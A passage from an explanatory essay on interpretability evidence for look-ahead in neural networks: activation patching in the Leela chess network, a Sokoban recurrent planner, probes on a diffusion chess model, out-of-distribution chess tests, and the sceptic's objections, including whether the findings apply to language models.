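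The mechanism also shows how local rules can add up to an algorithm. The rule "If a box will move right from this square, it will reach the next square" is as simple as many of the arithmetic heuristics. But the network applies the same few kernels to every square, and each step uses the routes that earlier steps have stored. Nobody has found such a compact description of all the heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B. The network learned on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4.

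The network's design makes this kind of algorithm easier to learn. A convolutional network uses the same weights on every part of the board, and a recurrent network can repeat a step many times. Leela's transformer also uses the same weights on every square, but it runs each layer only once per move, so it can't repeat a step in this way.

### What a sceptic can still say

The evidence from chess comes from unusual positions. Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5% of their original puzzles, and in 83% of those the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects they measured were weaker in the other puzzles. A selected sample is enough to support their claim, which is only that Leela looks ahead in some positions. How much look-ahead contributes to ordinary games is still unknown. This selection problem affects the Sokoban results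 less because they include tests on standard levels.

Learned patterns could also account for a horizon of three moves. A network that has seen many similar sacrifices might recognise "knight to g6, then rook to h4" as a single pattern and mark both squares. Patching h4 would then affect the first move even if the network never calculated what happens after the knight is captured. Some heads follow the moves of particular pieces, and one head is reused at different depths, which makes it less likely that the network relies on a list of complete patterns. Cruz accepts that these heads could still be parts of a flexible pattern matcher. Memorised routes are a much poorer explanation in Sokoban, because the plans can be 50 steps long and researchers have traced how the network builds them.

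Some evidence for look-ahead shows only that future moves can be decoded from a network's activity. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image-generating model trained to draw its next chess move. Probes predicted the opponent's reply and the player's following move better from the model's activity than from a description of the board that included the correct first move. This comparison makes it less likely that the probes were computing the later moves themselves. The experiments on Leela and the Sokoban network provide stronger evidence because changing the representations changed the networks' moves.

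Another test is to change the game, since a player that relies on familiar patterns should then get worse. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a different chess network, with 270 million parameters, to imitate the engine Stockfish. They removed from the training data positions that can arise only when a pawn becomes another piece, such as boards with three white queens. The network fully solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles.

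The network did worse in complete games of Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six at standard chess, fifth at Chess960 and last at Horde, a variant in which one side has only pawns. This could mean that its strength depends on familiar positions, but its Lichess ratings for standard chess and Chess960 were almost the same. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings, so they lose strength at Chess960 too, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. Since the researchers didn't examine how the network chooses its moves, the results can't show whether it looks ahead.

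The hardest objection to answer is that these findings may not apply to language models. Leela's network learned to predict the results of a search program, which directly rewards it for anticipating later moves. The Sokoban network earned most of its reward for finishing the puzzle. A language model learns mainly to predict the next token, which often doesn't require knowing how the text will end. Jenner and colleagues say their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models, and that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.
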